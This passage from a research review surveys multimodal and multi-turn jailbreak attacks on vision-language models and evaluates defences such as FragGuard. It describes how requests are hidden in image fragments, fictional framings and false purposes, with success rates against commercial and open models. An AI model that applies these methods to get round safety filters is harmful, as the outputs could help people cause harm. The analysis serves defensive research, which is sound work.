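The defences tested against MIDAS had mixed results. GPT-4o-mini, given the safety instructions of the guard model LlamaGuard, consistently classified the attack's inputs as safe. ShieldLM, a trained external filter, roughly halved the attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, from 99.2% to 48.8%. Self-Reminder, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, lowered it only to 88.1%. Three versions of such an instruction reduced the success rate much more for GPT-5-Chat, from 81.5% to between 22.0% and 39.9%, than for Gemini 2.5 Pro,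 from 92.2% to between 66.7% and 75.0%.

*DMN* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a second multi-image attack, which distributes an instruction over several images and adds an unrelated visual reasoning task. The paper reports similar success rates, above 90% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Sub-queries shown as images

Text-DJ breaks a request into smaller questions, as in decomposition over several turns, whereas MIDAS breaks up the request's words. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) describes the attack, which draws each question as text in its own small image, places these among images of unrelated general-knowledge questions, and sends them all to the model in one message. On 750 requests from HADES, the success rate ranged from 44.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 64.3% for GPT-4.1 mini.

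The researchers tested different numbers of parts on three open models. They also sent the three sub-queries and the unrelated questions as typed text.

| Model | Undivided, as an image | Two parts, as images | Three parts, as images | Three parts, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.1% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.1% | 38.0% | 52.7% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 22.1% | 54.7% | 57.6% | 20.3% |

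Chen, Xu and colleagues write that the undivided request "consistently fails", although it succeeded 9% to 22% of the time. Dividing it into three parts worked best of the numbers tried. The researchers say that more parts bring no further gain, but they give no figures for this. The attack depends on presenting the request visually as well as dividing it, since the same three sub-queries were much less effective as typed text (last column).

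The unrelated questions had a less consistent effect. Removing them lowered the attack's success rate from 48.1% to 30.5% on the smallest model and from 52.7% to 27.2% on the middle one, but only from 57.6% to 56.5% on the largest. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the attack is ineffective without distraction.

Text-DJ also passed most input filters. OpenAI's moderation service, which accepts images and text, blocked none of the inputs. Two versions of GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model that reasons before it decides, blocked 3.6% to 14.9% of them and lowered the attack success rate by at most 9.2 percentage points. Some of these inputs should have been easier to catch than a fully dispersed request. In the published example, on identity theft, one of the three sub-queries still mentions using stolen information.

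### Split pictures and models that produce images

An attacker can also cut a harmful picture into tiles and ask the model to work from the reassembled whole. *Decompose, Recompose, and Conquer* introduced an early attack of this type, called Image Decomposition. On the 280 requests of this type in MIR-SafetyBench, the success rate was 61.8% for GPT-4o, 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8.6% for GPT-5.1. Filters often miss the tiles because each contains little recognisable content. In an experiment on training data rather than live requests, *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) applied an 8-way split to harmful images, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 9% of the pieces. Models trained on the pieces that passed the filter could still connect them at rates well above chance.

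Models that produce images have the same weakness. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Safety*, mixed pieces of a harmful picture with harmless pictures in one image and asked the model to draw what the pieces showed together. They used 110 requests that GPT-5 had refused as plain text. The attack made GPT-5 produce a prohibited image for 98.2% of them and Gemini 1.5 Flash for 95.5%. The models consistently refused the harmful pictures when shown them whole.

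### One message or a conversation

MIDAS, Text-DJ, the requests in MIR-SafetyBench and the composite-image attack each take one message. Yu and colleagues compared their attack with Chain-of-Jailbreak, which starts with a harmless picture and asks the model to change it step by step over a conversation. Chain-of-Jailbreak succeeded on 3.6% of requests to GPT-5 and 55.0% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash. A defence that looks for escalation over several turns could recognise Chain-of-Jailbreak, but the one-message attacks have no earlier turns for it to compare.

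### What a defender could do

One option is to have a capable model read all the images and text together before the protected model answers. Lv and colleagues tested the image part of this on their 287 harmful image sets and 287 harmless ones. They also trained a guard model, MiShield-8B, for the task. The table compares sending the images in each set separately with merging them into one picture.

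| Model | Harmful sets flagged, separate | Harmful sets flagged, merged | Harmless sets flagged, separate | Harmless sets flagged, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 58.5% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 64.1% | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 71.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0% | 70.0% | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Reading the images together therefore requires a model that accepts several images and can reason across them. Merging the images into one, as an older filter would require, lowers detection by 15 to 30 percentage points in every model except Llama Guard 4, which misses nearly everything either way. The results for the three commercial models may be somewhat inflated, because Lv and colleagues used the same models to help label the data.

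Joint reading also causes false alarms, because a model can link unrelated pictures. MiShield interpreted a harmless set with a meat market and anatomical models as a trade in human remains. It also missed a harmful set by mistaking the coloured tablets for sweets. If 100 of every 10,000 sets were harmful, MiShield, at its test rates, would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 970 harmless ones. Ordinary pictures might cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless sets in this test served partly to check for such over-interpretation.

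A second option is to restate the combined request in words and then judge the restatement. In the bakery example, the restatement would be "write out the recipe for the ginger biscuits", which an ordinary text filter could recognise. Some defences that turn images into text take a similar approach. The restating model must combine the parts as well as the protected model can, or a puzzle that only the protected model can solve will get through. It must also describe the attacker's instructions without following them.

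Liu, Jia and colleagues tested a defence in which the model under attack used a safety checklist to assess the reconstructed request before answering. MIDAS still succeeded on 35.7% of requests to GPT-5-Chat and 67.3% to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the best of the simpler reminders, the rates were 22.0% and 66.7%. The researchers propose training models to look back at the recovered request before they finish an answer, but that defence would not be training-free. A separate model could instead check the restated request alone, without the attacker's role-play. This would avoid retraining the protected model but require extra computation.

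The defender can also check later, once the model has worked out the combined meaning. Monitoring the model's reasoning requires access to it and works only if the recovered request appears there in readable form. Checking the answer does not require the defender to solve the puzzle, but the system must hold the answer back until the check is complete.

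## Attacks that combine turns and images

An attacker can put part of a request in an image and use several turns to prepare the model for it. *REVEAL* (Jindal and Deshpande, 2025) tested an early version of this attack on five models, using 950 conversations with five to seven user messages each. The conversations began with a harmless topic, introduced a picture from a web search and ended with openly harmful requests. Models gave harmful answers more often than in single-turn tests, but the rates were low. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the most vulnerable model, gave at least one harmful answer in 16.55% of conversations.

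Three attacks published in 2026 have much higher reported success rates. Das and colleagues use an image that contains the harmful request and follow a fixed script of three turns. MAPA determines at each turn whether an image would help. iDecep gives the model a false but respectable reason for the request and may add a harmless photograph. Comparing them helps show how much of their success comes from the image, the conversation history or the framing (the purpose or setting the attacker gives for the request).

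### A fixed script of three turns

Das and colleagues took their images from MM-SafetyBench. Each shows a generated picture of a forbidden activity above a caption that names it. The attacker first asks a harmless question about the picture, then asks the model to treat the scene as fiction, and in the third turn asks for details of whatever the caption names, without repeating the caption's words. In the bakery example, the caption might read "the secret biscuit recipe", and no typed message would mention a recipe.

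Das and colleagues tested each model on 520 questions from MM-SafetyBench, taking 40 from each of its 13 scenarios because the scenarios differ in size. At the third turn, the attack succeeded on 91.50% of the questions with LLaVA-7B, 82.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77.31% with GPT-4o. The table compares two of these results with those of single-turn attacks, including SI-Attack, which shuffles the text and image of a harmful request. Asterisks mark figures that Das and colleagues copied from earlier papers.

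| Attack | Turns | LLaVA-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 1 | 72.14%* | 12.34% |
| SI-Attack | 1 | 62.68%* | 68.57%* |
| FigStep | 1 | 62.30% | 19.81% |
| Das and colleagues | 3 | 91.50% | 77.31% |

The copied figures weaken the comparison. The 72.14% comes from LLaVA-1.5 and all 1,680 questions, whereas Das and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.6 with 520 questions and used different judges. The most useful comparison is between the single-turn 12.34% and the three-turn 77.31% on GPT-4o, because Das and colleagues ran both attacks on the same dataset, but the wording of the request changed along with the number of turns. The best single-turn result on GPT-4o is SI-Attack's 68.57%, also a copied figure, which is only about nine points below the three-turn attack.

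Das and colleagues also scored the answers with a second pair of judges, replacing GPT-4 with the small model Mistral-7B and keeping Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 73.08% | 91.35% |
| LLaVA-13B | 24.42% | 16.54% |
| Qwen-7B | 25.00% | 52.31% |
| GPT-4o | 35.19% | 67.50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.71% | 68.09% |

The paper states that success rises from turn 2 to turn 3 in every model, but with these judges, LLaVA-13B gave 41 fewer harmful answers out of 520 at turn 3 than at turn 2. The change of judge also lowered the success rate at turn 3 by about 10 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a noticeable share of the original successes depended on GPT-4's scores. In a manual check of 65 answers per model, people counted one more success than the original judges for LLaVA-7B and three fewer for GPT-4o.

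Das and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-13B resisted better because larger models have stronger safety training, but there may be other reasons. The paper calls both LLaVA models version 1.6 yet cites version 1.5 for the larger one, and the two ran with different sampling settings. LLaVA-13B also seldom refused. Even with a defence that could replace its answers, only 10.19% of its third-turn replies were refusals, so most of the failed attacks probably ended in weak or irrelevant answers.

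The script does not adapt to the model's replies. According to *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, REVEAL's attack was limited because all its messages were written in advance. Das and colleagues' results suggest that this cannot be the full explanation, although the two studies used different requests and judges.

It is harder to say which turn matters. With LLaVA-7B, the fictional scene alone produced harmful answers to 73% of the requests. With GPT-4o, the rate nearly doubled when the attacker moved from fiction to the caption. The first turn may help too, since Zhu and colleagues found that models became easier to attack after describing a sensitive picture themselves. Das and colleagues similarly suggest that early cooperation makes a model less likely to notice the overall intent, but they did not test the third request without the first two turns.

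### MAPA: deciding when an image helps

*Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* introduced MAPA in February 2026. For each planned message, MAPA prepares three candidates: the text alone, the same text with a generated image, and a reworded text with its sensitive ideas moved into the image. It sends all three to the target model. If none succeeds, it keeps the answer closest in meaning to the harmful goal.

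MAPA then checks for progress by comparing the chosen answer with the previous turn's answer and with the model's answer to the same message without any history. If the new answer is closer to the goal and the history helped, MAPA moves to the next turn. If the history appears to have made the answer worse, it goes back one turn and replaces the earlier message. Otherwise, it rewrites the current message. When an attempt fails, an attacker model uses the record to plan another, up to a total of three attempts.

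On 60 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, MAPA succeeded on 98.3% with LLaVA-1.6-7B, 100% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91.7% with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Against GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded on 88.3%, compared with 53.3% for Chain of Attack, an earlier text-only method that also adjusts its approach during the conversation. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the usual judge, MAPA scored 93.3% and Chain of Attack 73.3%. MAPA also succeeded on most requests when the open models used either of two defences.

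Adding generated images to Chain of Attack's messages lowered its average success rate on the three open models from 70.6% to 57.2%. Pictures of a bomb or a riot can reveal an aim that the text has kept vague. About four fifths of the drop came from Llama-3.2, where the success rate fell from 63.3% to 31.7%. The rate fell by only 6.7 points (four requests) on LLaVA and 1.7 points (one request) on Qwen. Images from UltraBreak, a method for making jailbreak images that work across models, lowered the average less, to 67.1%.

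MAPA's components show a similar pattern. The next table gives success rates under different restrictions on what MAPA could send, measured on a smaller sample of 30 requests with one attempt each.

| Allowed messages | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Text only | 76.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Original text with an image | 73.3% | 70.0% | 43.3% | 62.2% |
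| Reworded text with an image | 60.0% | 63.3% | 20.0% | 47.8% |

Text alone worked better than either combination with images on every model. Moving the sensitive ideas from the text into the picture worked worst, partly because the reworded message no longer made clear what the attacker wanted. Yet when MAPA could choose, messages with images made up most of the turns in successful attacks on LLaVA and Qwen, and the most common choice for the first turn was a message with its sensitive ideas moved into the picture. Whether an image helps the attacker may therefore depend on when it is used in the conversation.

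With all three attempts, the full version succeeded on an average of 88.9% of the 30 requests, and a text-only version on 82.2%. The 6.7-point difference amounts to two requests per model. It may also overstate the value of images, because the full version tries three candidates per turn and the text-only version tries one. Disabling the rules for advancing, rewriting and going back had a larger effect, lowering the average to 76.7%. Replacing the planning after failures with plain repetition lowered it to 84.4%.

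Extra attempts also explain some of MAPA's lead over older attacks. When Chain of Attack could retry until it had used about as many queries as MAPA, its average success rate on the 60 requests rose from 70.6% to 85.0%, compared with 96.7% for MAPA. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that rules for retrying and backtracking gave moderate gains, and that repeated sampling from one fixed strategy could rival more elaborate ways of varying the attack.

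### Safe completion

The third attack targets models that no longer simply choose between answering and refusing. Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request, which makes the result sensitive to wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, refused an openly suspicious request about igniting fireworks material but fully answered a neutral, technical request for the same information.

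OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completion, which judges the answer instead. The model may answer fully, give only general information that stays within the safety policy, or refuse and suggest safe alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Helpfulness includes both doing what the user asked and offering useful alternatives. Suppose a user asks for something the model may discuss only in general terms. A complete answer might have helpfulness $h = 0.9$ but safety $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6. The training therefore encourages the model to add something useful when it refuses. If the safety score does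 not reflect a harmful detail in that addition, the training rewards the detail as well.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5, using about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. Safe completion made answers to dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) safer, while safety on openly malicious requests stayed similar. It also made the remaining failures less severe. Under the new policy, the model should still refuse to give even normally permitted general information to a user who announces a plan to cause harm, so attackers still have a reason to hide their purpose.

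### iDecep: a false purpose

*Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* describes iDecep, an attack built around such a false purpose. Unlike in Crescendo, the attacker raises the sensitive subject from the start but gives a legitimate-sounding reason. In the bakery example, the attacker could claim to be a food inspector writing a report on allergens and ask about the biscuits' ingredients straight away. Each new question builds on part of the model's last answer and keeps to the same story. If the early answers offer several promising points, the attacker pursues each in its own branch.

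The paper separates two kinds of success. In a direct success, the model gives the harmful answer that the attacker wanted. In an indirect success, which the paper calls para-jailbreaking, the model declines but includes harmful information in the alternatives it offers. The probability of a successful attack is the sum

$$P_{\text{attack}} = P_{\text{direct}} + P_{\text{para}},$$

where the second term covers only conversations in which the alternatives are harmful and the model has given no harmful direct answer up to that point.

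The next table shows the results on 100 AdvBench requests. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus wrote the attacker's messages. In the image version, each request came with a harmless picture from the internet.

| Model | Text: total | Direct | Indirect | With image: total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 96% | 0% | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 98% | 0% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
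| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 25% | 34% | 65% | 34% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 12% | 51% | 84% | 23% | 61% |

On 100 text requests from ClearHarm, a benchmark about chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, the total attack success rate was 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63% for GPT-5. The success rates of Crescendo and Chain of Attack never exceeded 3% against these two models on either text benchmark.

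GPT-5 gave far fewer direct answers than GPT-4o, so most of its measured failures depend on what counts as a harmful alternative. In the paper's main example, the attacker pretends to work for the police and asks GPT-5 about a biological subject. GPT-5 declines to give procedural steps but lists specialised laboratory equipment with explanations, which the paper counts as a successful attack. Yuan and colleagues describe a policy that allows general information unless it materially helps someone cause harm, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a list of equipment does. A judge with a stricter definition of success might therefore count considerably fewer failures for GPT-5, though the direct answers would still count.

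The results also do not establish that safe completion causes indirect failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had many too, though the paper attributes safe-completion training only to GPT-5. A proper test could use the two models that Yuan and colleagues trained, which differ only in safety method. The paper gives a mathematical argument that a false purpose raises the risk of indirect failure. But the argument assumes that at some turn the deceptive attack is at least as likely as an ordinary one to reach a refusal that offers harmful alternatives, which is close to what it is meant to prove.

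### The image, the history or the framing

Images do not reliably help an attacker. In iDecep, adding them raised the success rate by 21 percentage points on GPT-5 and six on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while success on the other two models was already too high to rise much. Even the 21-point gain is uncertain, because changing the model that wrote the attacker's messages shifted text-only results by about as much. When the older GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced Qwen-Plus, text-only success rose from 63% to 79% on GPT-5 and fell from 59% to 36% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

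The content of the picture probably matters. Generated pictures of harmful subjects weakened Chain of Attack in the MAPA experiments. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, harmless photographs barely changed the same attack's success rate, which went from 34% to 36% on GPT-4o and from 44% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two papers used different models and judges, but their results are consistent with the idea that a visibly harmful picture makes the model more likely to refuse, while a harmless one does not.

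Human attackers had similar results with single messages. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 experienced testers write 363 pairs of prompts, each pairing an image version with a text-only version of the same strategy. Across four models, the text-only prompts were slightly more effective, although Qwen VL Plus gave more harmful answers to the image versions. In 211 of the pairs, the image was harmless and the harmful content was in the text, so the study provides little evidence about attacks that hide the request in the image.

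The image is more essential in the attack by Das and colleagues, because it contains the only explicit statement of the request. Without it, the third message would have no subject. To measure the image's contribution, an experimenter would have to type the caption into the message and keep everything else the same.

Evidence is mixed on whether earlier turns make an attack more effective. GPT-4o's harmful answers increased between the second and third turns of the script, and SafeMT found increases over longer conversations even when the image was random noise. But *VRSA* (2025), an attack that spreads a chain of reasoning over several pictures with explanatory text, succeeded 66% of the time both in a single turn and over several turns, with nearly the same average toxicity scores (3.94 and 3.90). In the multi-turn version, the model described the pictures one at a time before reasoning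 about all of them. If the pictures already contain the full chain, earlier turns add little. In MAPA, earlier turns are useful only when they bring the answer closer to the goal, and the attack discards those that do not.

A long history is also not enough against newer models. Crescendo and Chain of Attack, which both build up a conversation, almost always failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while iDecep often succeeded against them without any image. This is the best evidence that framing matters, and the high rate of harmful answers to the fictional scene in LLaVA-7B also supports it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of framing, because iDecep also explores several branches and can ask for new replies, which gives it more chances, and it counts harmful alternatives that other attacks are not designed to obtain. A better test would keep the branches and the number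 of queries and remove only the false purpose.

The three attacks differ in what a defender could detect. The script of Das and colleagues uses the same image in every turn, so a filter that reads text in images could find the caption before the model answers. With MAPA, a defender who sees the target's traffic might notice repeated versions of the same message, sent with and without images. iDecep is harder to recognise from the user's messages, because they stay on one subject and fit the stated purpose. A defender would have to judge how much the model's answers, including the alternatives it offers after a refusal, help someone cause harm.

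## FragGuard: checking the answer piece by piece

FragGuard looks for harm in the model's answer and ignores the request. An attacker can hide a request in many ways, but the answer is useful to them only if it contains the harmful content in a form they can read, and a language model may be able to recognise that content too. Das and colleagues tested FragGuard only against their own three-turn attack.

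### The algorithm

After the protected model finishes its answer, FragGuard splits the answer into response fragments $F_1, \dots, F_N$ of 400 tokens each, though the last is usually shorter. Three off-the-shelf language models, the defender models, each score every fragment for harm from 1 to 5, following written instructions. Das and colleagues chose models of different kinds: OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Meta's open Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

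If $D_j(F_k)$ is the score that defender model $j$ gives to fragment $k$, the score for the whole answer is the highest of them all:

$$T = \max_{j}\,\max_{k}\,D_j(F_k).$$

If $T$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the user receives a fixed refusal instead of the answer. Otherwise the answer goes through unchanged.

Suppose the bakery's chatbot writes a 700-token answer that starts with the history of ginger biscuits and ends with part of the secret recipe. FragGuard cuts it into one fragment of 400 tokens and one of 300, and the defender models give these scores:

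| Defender model | First fragment | Second fragment |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 2 |

The highest score is 4, so with $\tau = 3$ the customer gets a refusal. The average score is about 2.2, so a rule based on the average would have let the answer through. Under the maximum rule, one high score from any model on any fragment blocks the whole answer.

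Das and colleagues compare FragGuard with a simpler version in which the same three models score the answer as a whole. In the example, the harmless history might make the whole answer look mild, with scores of 3, 2 and 2, so the answer would pass.

The paper does not state the value of the threshold $\tau$. If the scores are whole numbers, FragGuard blocks every fragment that scores 4 or 5 when $\tau$ is 3, but only those that score 5 when $\tau$ is 4. The choice affects how much harm gets through and how many harmless answers FragGuard refuses, so nobody can reproduce the defence exactly from the description.

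FragGuard splits an answer into fragments by length alone, regardless of how the attacker fragmented the request. It would cut a 700-token answer into two pieces even if the request were spread over four turns and three images. The defender models do not receive the user's messages, the images or the earlier conversation, so a visual puzzle or a false purpose cannot mislead them directly, although some of the attacker's framing may reappear in the answer.

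However, FragGuard's observation scope is narrower than a single turn, because it covers the model's answer but not the user's message. Without the conversation, the defender models may not be able to tell what an answer refers to. A list of quantities and oven temperatures looks harmless if the fragment does not mention that it belongs to a secret recipe. FragGuard also scores each answer separately, so it cannot detect a decomposition attack in which every answer is harmless and only the combination reveals the recipe.

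### Earlier defences that check the answer

Researchers had used language models to check answers since at least 2023. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, gave a finished answer to a second copy of the model or to a different model, and asked whether the text was harmful. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each, and reported that the check reduced attack success to "virtually 0".

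The harmful answers were a fairly easy test, because Phute and colleagues selected explicitly harmful ones by hand for Llama 2. False alarms depended heavily on the checking model and on whether the question about harm came before or after the text. GPT-3.5 raised none on its own harmless answers. Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers when the question came first, but 9% when it came last. On harmless answers from GPT-3.5, the same change cut Llama 2's false alarms from 80% to 38%. FragGuard puts its scoring instructions in a system prompt before the text, the order that gave Llama 2 more false alarms, although newer models may be less sensitive to it.

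The check by Phute and colleagues did much worse in a larger test. In *AutoDefense*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,950 answers from GPT-3.5 to 390 harmful questions, using a jailbreak that succeeded 55.74% of the time. The check lowered this rate only to 43.64%, while AutoDefense lowered it to 7.95%. AutoDefense divides the work between several copies of a model. One infers the intention behind the answer, another infers the request that could have produced it, and a third judges whether the answer is acceptable. Using a single copy for all three steps gave a rate of 9.44%, so most of the improvement over the simpler check did not depend on having several copies.

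Like FragGuard, AutoDefense withholds the user's prompt from its models, because a jailbreak in the prompt could mislead them too. But this also deprives them of useful information. Zeng and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a trained guard model, and the attack succeeded 29.44% of the time when Llama Guard read only the answer and 21.28% when it also read the prompt.

Adding more checking models also has drawbacks. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wit and Pang, 2025) repeated the AutoDefense experiment with three jailbreaks. The versions with several checking models missed fewer harmful answers but raised more false alarms and needed more computation. The results also varied with the attack.

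*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) had already described the simple check for multimodal models before FragGuard, along with a fixed refusal for any answer that the checking model considers harmful. FragGuard also splits the answer into pieces and uses the highest score from three different models.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) groups safety filters by whether they run before, during or after the model writes its answer. FragGuard runs afterwards. Some other output checks run while the model is still writing, including the one in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its developers trained the output classifier and chose a less accurate design because it was easier to run on an answer as it appeared.

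### Results on the three-turn attack

The main test used the 520 third-turn answers from each of LLaVA-7B and GPT-4o. The judges were again GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a score of 4 or more from either counted as a successful attack. The next table shows the attack success rate, with the mean toxicity score in brackets.

| Defence | LLaVA-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.50% (4.64) | 77.31% (3.82) |
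| Whole answer scored | 4.42% (1.19) | 13.46% (1.14) |
| FragGuard | 0.96% (1.06) | 8.08% (1.12) |

Most of the reduction comes from having three models check the answer, whether or not it is divided. Scoring the whole answer lowered the success rate by 87 percentage points for LLaVA-7B and 64 for GPT-4o. Dividing the answer, as FragGuard does, lowered it by a further 3.5 and 5.4 points, or 18 and 28 answers out of 520. Those answers were still a substantial share of the successful attacks that whole-answer scoring had missed, about four fifths on LLaVA-7B and two fifths on GPT-4o.

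Das and colleagues then repeated the test with Mistral-7B in place of o1 as a defender and in place of GPT-4 as a judge. This time they included all five target models and reported refusal rates.

| Protected model | Success, no defence | Success, whole answer | Success, FragGuard | Refusals, whole answer | Refusals, FragGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 91.35% | 6.35% | 1.15% | 85.19% | 90.00% |
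| LLaVA-13B | 16.54% | 6.35% | 4.42% | 10.19% | 13.46% |
| Qwen-7B | 52.31% | 15.00% | 7.31% | 37.50% | 46.54% |
| GPT-4o | 67.50% | 3.50% | 0.00% | 33.27% | 80.38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.09% | 35.01% | 0.58% | 33.46% | 88.78% |

FragGuard gave the lowest attack success rate on every model. The largest difference was on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the whole-answer check let through about half of the harmful answers and FragGuard stopped nearly all of them. At the second turn, when the attacker asks for a fictional scene, the whole-answer check lowered the success rate on GPT-4o only from 35.19% to 28.27%, while FragGuard lowered it to 0.58%.

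The manual check of 65 outputs per model also covered FragGuard in the main test. People found one successful attack on LLaVA-7B and four on GPT-4o, the same counts as the judge models, and the mean scores also matched. This agreement is less informative than it looks, because most of the outputs were presumably the same fixed refusal, which is easy to score. The sample is also small, so four successes in 65 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 15%.

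### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the published numbers contradict each other. Suppose a share $p$ of the outputs score at least 4. The others score at least 1, so the mean score must satisfy

$$\text{mean} \ge 4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p.$$

For GPT-4o in the main test, the whole-answer check has $p = 0.1346$, so the mean cannot be below 1.40, but the paper reports 1.14. FragGuard has $p = 0.0808$, which gives a minimum possible mean of 1.24, but the paper reports 1.12. The LLaVA-7B figures satisfy the rule.

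Either the success rates for GPT-4o are too high or the means are too low. If the mean of 1.12 were right, at most 4% of the outputs could have scored 4 or more. The manual check suggests that the mean is less reliable, since the people and the judge models both gave the sample of 65 outputs a mean score of 1.75.

The second test contains another contradiction. Both defences change an answer only by replacing it with a refusal, so the attack success rate cannot fall by more than the refusal rate, apart from small differences when a judge scores the same text twice. For GPT-4o, the whole-answer check supposedly lowered the success rate by 64 percentage points, from 67.50% to 3.50%, even though only 33.27% of the answers were refusals.

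A misplaced decimal point could explain this. No whole number of successes out of 520 gives 3.50%, but 182 successes give exactly 35.0%. That rate would also fit the refusal rate and the reported mean score of 2.38, and it would almost match the result for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If 35.0% is the correct figure, the paper understates FragGuard's advantage over the whole-answer check on GPT-4o in the second test.

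The defender and judge models are also too closely related for the measurement to be independent. In the main test, o1 and the judge GPT-4 both come from OpenAI, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the judge Gemini 2.5 Flash both come from Google. In the second test, Mistral-7B is both a defender and a judge. An answer gets past FragGuard only if Mistral-7B gives its fragments low scores, and Mistral-7B then helps decide whether that answer is harmful. It will probably miss the same kinds of harm in both roles. The 0.00% for GPT-4o therefore means that the two judges found no successful attacks, and a judge from a different family might find some.

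*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a multimodal benchmark of safety risks specific to Korean culture, shows how to check for such effects. Three of its 12 target models belonged to the same family as one of its two judges. *KSAFE-MM* also scored these three with only the unrelated judge, and none of their ranks changed by more than two places. This is reassuring about judges that share a family with their targets, but the check does not cover a model that filters the answers and then judges what remains.

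### Does dividing the answer help?

Das and colleagues attribute FragGuard's advantage to dilution. A harmful passage may barely change the score of a long, mostly harmless answer, but it affects the score of a short fragment more. However, they limited the protected models' answers to 768 tokens, so FragGuard never had more than two fragments to score. Their experiments do not show how it would perform on the much longer answers current models can write.

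*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) provides evidence for dilution. The study hid short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 settings of existing guard models. On average, the guard models recognised 76% of the harmful texts when the total length was 250 words and 25% when it was 32,000 words. When repetitions of the harmful text filled the extra space, recognition fell only from 85% to 68%. The loss therefore came mainly from the shrinking share of harmful text rather than from length itself.

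Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy very similar to FragGuard's. They cut the text into chunks, had one guard model classify each chunk, and flagged the whole text if the model flagged any chunk. The table below gives the average F1 score of six guard models. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and higher is better.

| Length of text | Whole text | Chunks of 256 words | Chunks of 512 words |
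|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 82.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| 500 words | 80.7 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 words | 73.8 | 79.2 | 77.8 |
| 4,000 words | 59.8 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| 32,000 words | 40.2 | 78.1 | 77.5 |

A 768-token answer in English has very roughly 575 words, and a 400-token fragment about 300. In these experiments, dividing texts of that length made almost no difference. The benefit was clear from 1,000 words and very large for long texts. It also depended on the guard model, and one that already handled long texts well gained nothing on average. These results support the principle behind FragGuard but do not explain why it helped with answers as short as those Das and colleagues tested.

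One possible reason is that FragGuard has more chances to flag an answer. With two fragments, it takes the highest of six scores, whereas the whole-answer check takes the highest of three. The defender models run at a temperature of 0.3, so their scores for the same text can vary. A fair comparison would have each model score the whole answer twice and take the highest of the six scores.

Extra chances probably cannot explain the whole difference in the second test. The whole-answer check refused about 33% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's third-turn answers. Two completely independent rounds of scoring at that rate would refuse about 55%, since $1 - 0.67^2 \approx 0.55$. FragGuard refused 80% and 89%, so the defender models seem to have given fragments higher scores than complete answers. This may differ from the LongGuard results because FragGuard uses general-purpose models with written instructions,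 while Chen and colleagues used models trained to classify harm.

Higher scores are an improvement only if they rise mainly for harmful answers. A defence can lower its refusal threshold without getting better at separating harmful from harmless text, just as the blank image made some models refuse more of everything.

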